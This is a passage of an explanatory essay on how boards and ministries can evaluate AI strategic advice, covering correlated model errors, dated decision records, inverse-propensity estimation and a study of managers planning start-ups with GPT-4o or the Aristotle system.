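Asking a second model is easy, but its agreement is weaker evidence when the two models tend to make the same errors. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time and both recommend delivery. If their errors are independent, the chance that they are right is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 84%, which passes the 80% threshold. If the second model repeats the first one's verdict in half of all cases, because both learned from similar text, the chance is 75%. If it always does, the chance is still 70%. The directors cannot distinguish these three cases from the agreement alone.

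In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Camuffo and colleagues (2026) had two models and two human experts rate the same business ideas. They measured agreement with κ, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On an idea's probability of success, κ was 0.636 between the two models but only about 0.25 between the models and the experts. The models' closer agreement looks like a result of shared habits, though both may have picked up something the experts missed. On the quality of the ideas, the models hardly agreed (κ of 0.07). Because κ counts matching scores, some of that disagreement may come from one model marking more strictly.

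Disagreement between the models is more useful than agreement. When they give opposite answers, at least one is wrong, and the directors can look for the assumption behind the difference.

The directors can also decline the advice. That is right when the possible loss is large and the evidence is thin, but it isn't always the cautious choice. If the chain will lose 20 million by carrying on as before, turning down a plan with an even chance of preventing that loss is also a gamble, and the directors will never learn whether the plan would have worked.

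### Are human advisers any easier to check?

Companies and ministries have followed consultants' advice for decades without knowing what would have happened otherwise, and consulting firms' brochures list only their successes. Refusing AI advice because it can't be checked would mean refusing McKinsey's advice and the directors' own hunches on the same grounds.

In some ways an AI system is easier to check than a person. Directors can ask a model the same question a hundred times at little cost, changing one fact each time, and keep every answer. The model can answer each version with no memory of the others, which a consultant can't do.

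But a consultant who has advised grocers for 20 years will still be the same person next year, while a developer may replace an AI model within months. Prospective clients can call a consultant's former clients. Different consultants also make partly separate mistakes, whereas one widely used model can make the same mistake everywhere, which matters more to a government than to any one firm. A consulting firm also has money and a reputation to lose.

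The comparison is a good reason to doubt that hiring a person solves the problem, but it does not lower the threshold. If the advice must have an 80% chance of being right, neither adviser has shown that theirs does, and the directors should limit the loss whichever one they follow.

### What to write down before acting

Felipe Csaszar, in his contribution to the *Strategy Science* special issue *Can AI Do Strategy?*, thinks that AI can do strategy if people make strategy verifiable. He doesn't expect the way there to be a chief executive asking a language model for the firm's next move. An operator can make a start on its own decisions by keeping a dated record, which should contain:

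- the question exactly as the operator put it, with the model's name and version;
- every option considered, including the ones nobody liked;
- a forecast for each option, with a probability, a measure and the date on which to check it;
- what the AI system advised, what the operator did, and why;
- who made the decision.

For the grocery chain, one line might be, "If we build delivery, there is a 60% chance of more than 200,000 orders in year one. If there are fewer than 120,000, the argument for convenience was wrong." If that line is undated and only 110,000 orders come in, the directors may believe in year two that they had expected that number all along.

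People are most likely to leave out their reasons for rejecting advice. Recording those reasons makes a later evaluation more credible and helps show whether the organisation scrutinises the advice it receives. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, a trade article, recommends logging every disagreement with an AI recommendation, because company policies name accountable leaders but only the log shows whether they ever use their authority. If a log contains no disagreements in 200 recommendations, the advice could have been excellent, but a board would want to check that people had read it.

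Keeping records does not remove selection bias, but making some choices at random can reduce it. When two options look almost equally good, the operator can flip a coin and record that it did. If the ministry expects two training schemes to differ in value by no more than 1 million, choosing between them at random costs at most half a million on average and adds one randomised choice to the ministry's records.

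### Estimating a strategy the operator didn't follow

With recorded probabilities, an evaluator can estimate how things would have gone under a different rule, such as always doing what the AI system said. The method, *inverse-propensity estimation*, gives less likely choices more weight, as the ministry's lottery between forecasts did:

V = (1/n) × Σ M_i × Y_i / p_i.

Here n is the number of decisions, Y_i is the result of decision i, and p_i is the probability that the lottery would pick the AI system's choice. M_i is 1 if the lottery picked it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the ministry has made four such decisions and measures the number of people placed in work per 100 participants.

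| Decision | Chance of the AI system's choice | Did the lottery pick it? | Result | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Yes | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 50% | No | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 80% | Yes | 40 | 50 |
| 4 | 50% | No | 26 | 0 |

The estimate for always following the AI system is 110/4 = 27.5 placements. The same calculation with decisions 2 and 4 gives (40 + 52)/4 = 23 for never following it. The advice therefore seems to add 4.5 placements.

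The weights correct for the lottery. If following the advice in decision 3 would produce 40 placements, the evaluator has an 80% chance of counting 50 and a 20% chance of counting zero, which averages 40. The method works only if the operator recorded the true probabilities and gave every option a real chance.

The estimate is also very noisy, because four decisions are far too few. If the coin in the first decision had landed the other way, the estimate for always following the AI system would have been 50/4 = 12.5 instead of 27.5.

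The problem becomes much worse when choices build on one another. A delivery strategy might involve ten decisions in a row, such as where to put the first warehouse, whether to charge for delivery and when to expand. The later advice depends on what the chain has already done, so the evaluator needs a history that matches the strategy at every step. If the chain flipped a fair coin each time, the chance of this is

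(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024.

The evaluator would count a matching history 1,024 times and every other history as zero. Even with 100 chains that each flipped ten coins, there is a 91% chance that none matches, and the estimate is then zero whatever the strategy is worth.

The chain can raise the share of histories that match the AI system's strategy to about 35% by following its advice with a probability of 90% at each step. But almost none will then match the opposite strategy, which leaves little to compare with. The chain would do better to randomise only two or three important choices and make the rest in the usual way. The evaluator then learns the effects of those choices, given how the rest of the plan was carried out, but not the effect of the strategy as a whole.

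### Who questions the advice and who hands over the task

Records and lotteries help only if the people using the AI system still make their own judgements. In December 2024, Camuffo and colleagues ran an experiment to test how the system's design affects this. They asked 976 managers, recruited online, to plan a profitable technology start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. Everyone first wrote a plan alone and estimated its chance of success. Then one group revised it alone, another could chat with GPT-4o, and a third used a small version of Aristotle, Bocconi's system for strategic reasoning.

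This version of Aristotle also ran on GPT-4o. One assistant read each message and passed it to either a second, which proposed theories of how the business would create value, or a third, which explained and coached. The screens looked the same, so the managers with GPT-4o also thought they were using Aristotle.

Two experts then rated all the plans from 1 to 5 without knowing which managers had had help. The table shows how much more the figures rose between the two versions for managers who had help than for those who worked alone.

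| Group | Tool | Managers' own estimate of success (points) | Experts' rating of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All managers | GPT-4o | +1.7 | +0.26 |
| All managers | Aristotle | +3.3 | no detectable change |
| Managers with a PhD | Aristotle | +8.4 | no detectable change |
| Ten or more years in management | Aristotle | +4.0 | +0.42 |

The managers who worked alone also raised their estimates, by about 5 points, merely by rereading their plans.

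Aristotle made the average manager more confident in the plan without improving it, the same pattern as in the Nvidia forecasts. Experienced managers were the exception. Camuffo and colleagues say that these managers improved without inflated confidence, but in their own table, experienced managers' confidence in their plans rose by 0.39 on a seven-point scale. That increase was statistically significant and larger than the average manager's. Their self-reported tendency to rely on AI did not rise detectably. If their plans were better, some extra confidence was justified, so it is hard to establish whether their confidence was inflated.

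The managers' messages may explain why the groups differed. Of the managers who used either tool, 39% sent only one message. Among PhDs, 64% of those with Aristotle did so, compared with 34% of those with GPT-4o, and the PhDs with Aristotle more often asked the system to do the whole task. Experienced managers with Aristotle more often asked it to evaluate or refine what they had written. Over the whole experiment, requests to do the whole task fell from 32% of first messages to 19% of third messages, either because people became more critical as they continued or because more critical people were more likely to continue.

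The researchers randomised the tool but not how people used it, so we can't tell from the messages whether questioning the system caused the improvement. The study included only 113 PhDs and 184 experienced managers, and the managers' gain in quality was only just significant (p = 0.046) among many outcomes tested. Quality here means the approval of two experts, since nobody launched the start-ups. The finding fits the Kenyan trial, where stronger business owners seemed to get more from the same assistant, but neither study provides a way to tell in advance who will use a system well.

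Camuffo and colleagues advise organisations to look at how often people revise decisions and how they search for information, rather than rely on what people say about their use of AI. A board could use the dated record for this. If the directors write down their view before they open the AI system's paper, the record will show how often the paper changed it. Writing first does not prevent overconfidence, though, since it occurred in the experiment even though every manager wrote first.

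### Who answers for a failed recommendation

Someone has to answer for a failed strategy, and an AI system can't. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how far governments have already brought AI into their work. The British government says that its Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Once officials use such summaries in a decision, the tool's filtering becomes part of that decision.

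The AI ethicist Joanna Bryson told Stokel-Walker that governments need systems they can audit, with someone accountable for who did what and when. She worries that an outage, a sudden change to a model or pressure from its supplier could alter decisions that depend on the model. The ministry's record of the model and its version would help with sudden changes, because a later inquiry could at least see that the system had changed.

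Courts are better at judging how a government made a decision than whether the decision was good. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Stokel-Walker that if American officials don't follow the required procedures, a judge can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious". A court can do that as soon as someone sues, without waiting for the rule's results or estimating what would have happened without it. An official who lets AI draft the reasons for a rule and doesn't check them risks having the rule struck down, even if it would have worked.

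In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts generally ask whether directors informed themselves and acted in good faith, rather than whether their decision made money. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on people they reasonably believe to be experts. It is less clear that a chatbot counts as such a person, so directors who want that protection have reason to ask someone with relevant experience to review the advice and sign it.

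Suppliers have so far compensated clients for errors that anyone could check. Deloitte refunded part of its fee to the Australian government over invented references and a fabricated quotation, but stood by its recommendations. To get money back for a bad recommendation, a government would have to prove what another option would have achieved.

Delegating work can also weaken people's sense of responsibility. People Managing People reports research led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in which people became much less honest when they gave an AI system a goal and let it choose the method. A board delegates in this way when it asks for the most profitable plan without saying what it is unwilling to do for that profit.

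The minister who approves the vocational training programme may well have left the post by the fourth year, when its results arrive. A successor will have to explain the choice to parliament, and can do so only if the minister's officials recorded the options, what the AI system predicted for each and who decided to follow its advice.
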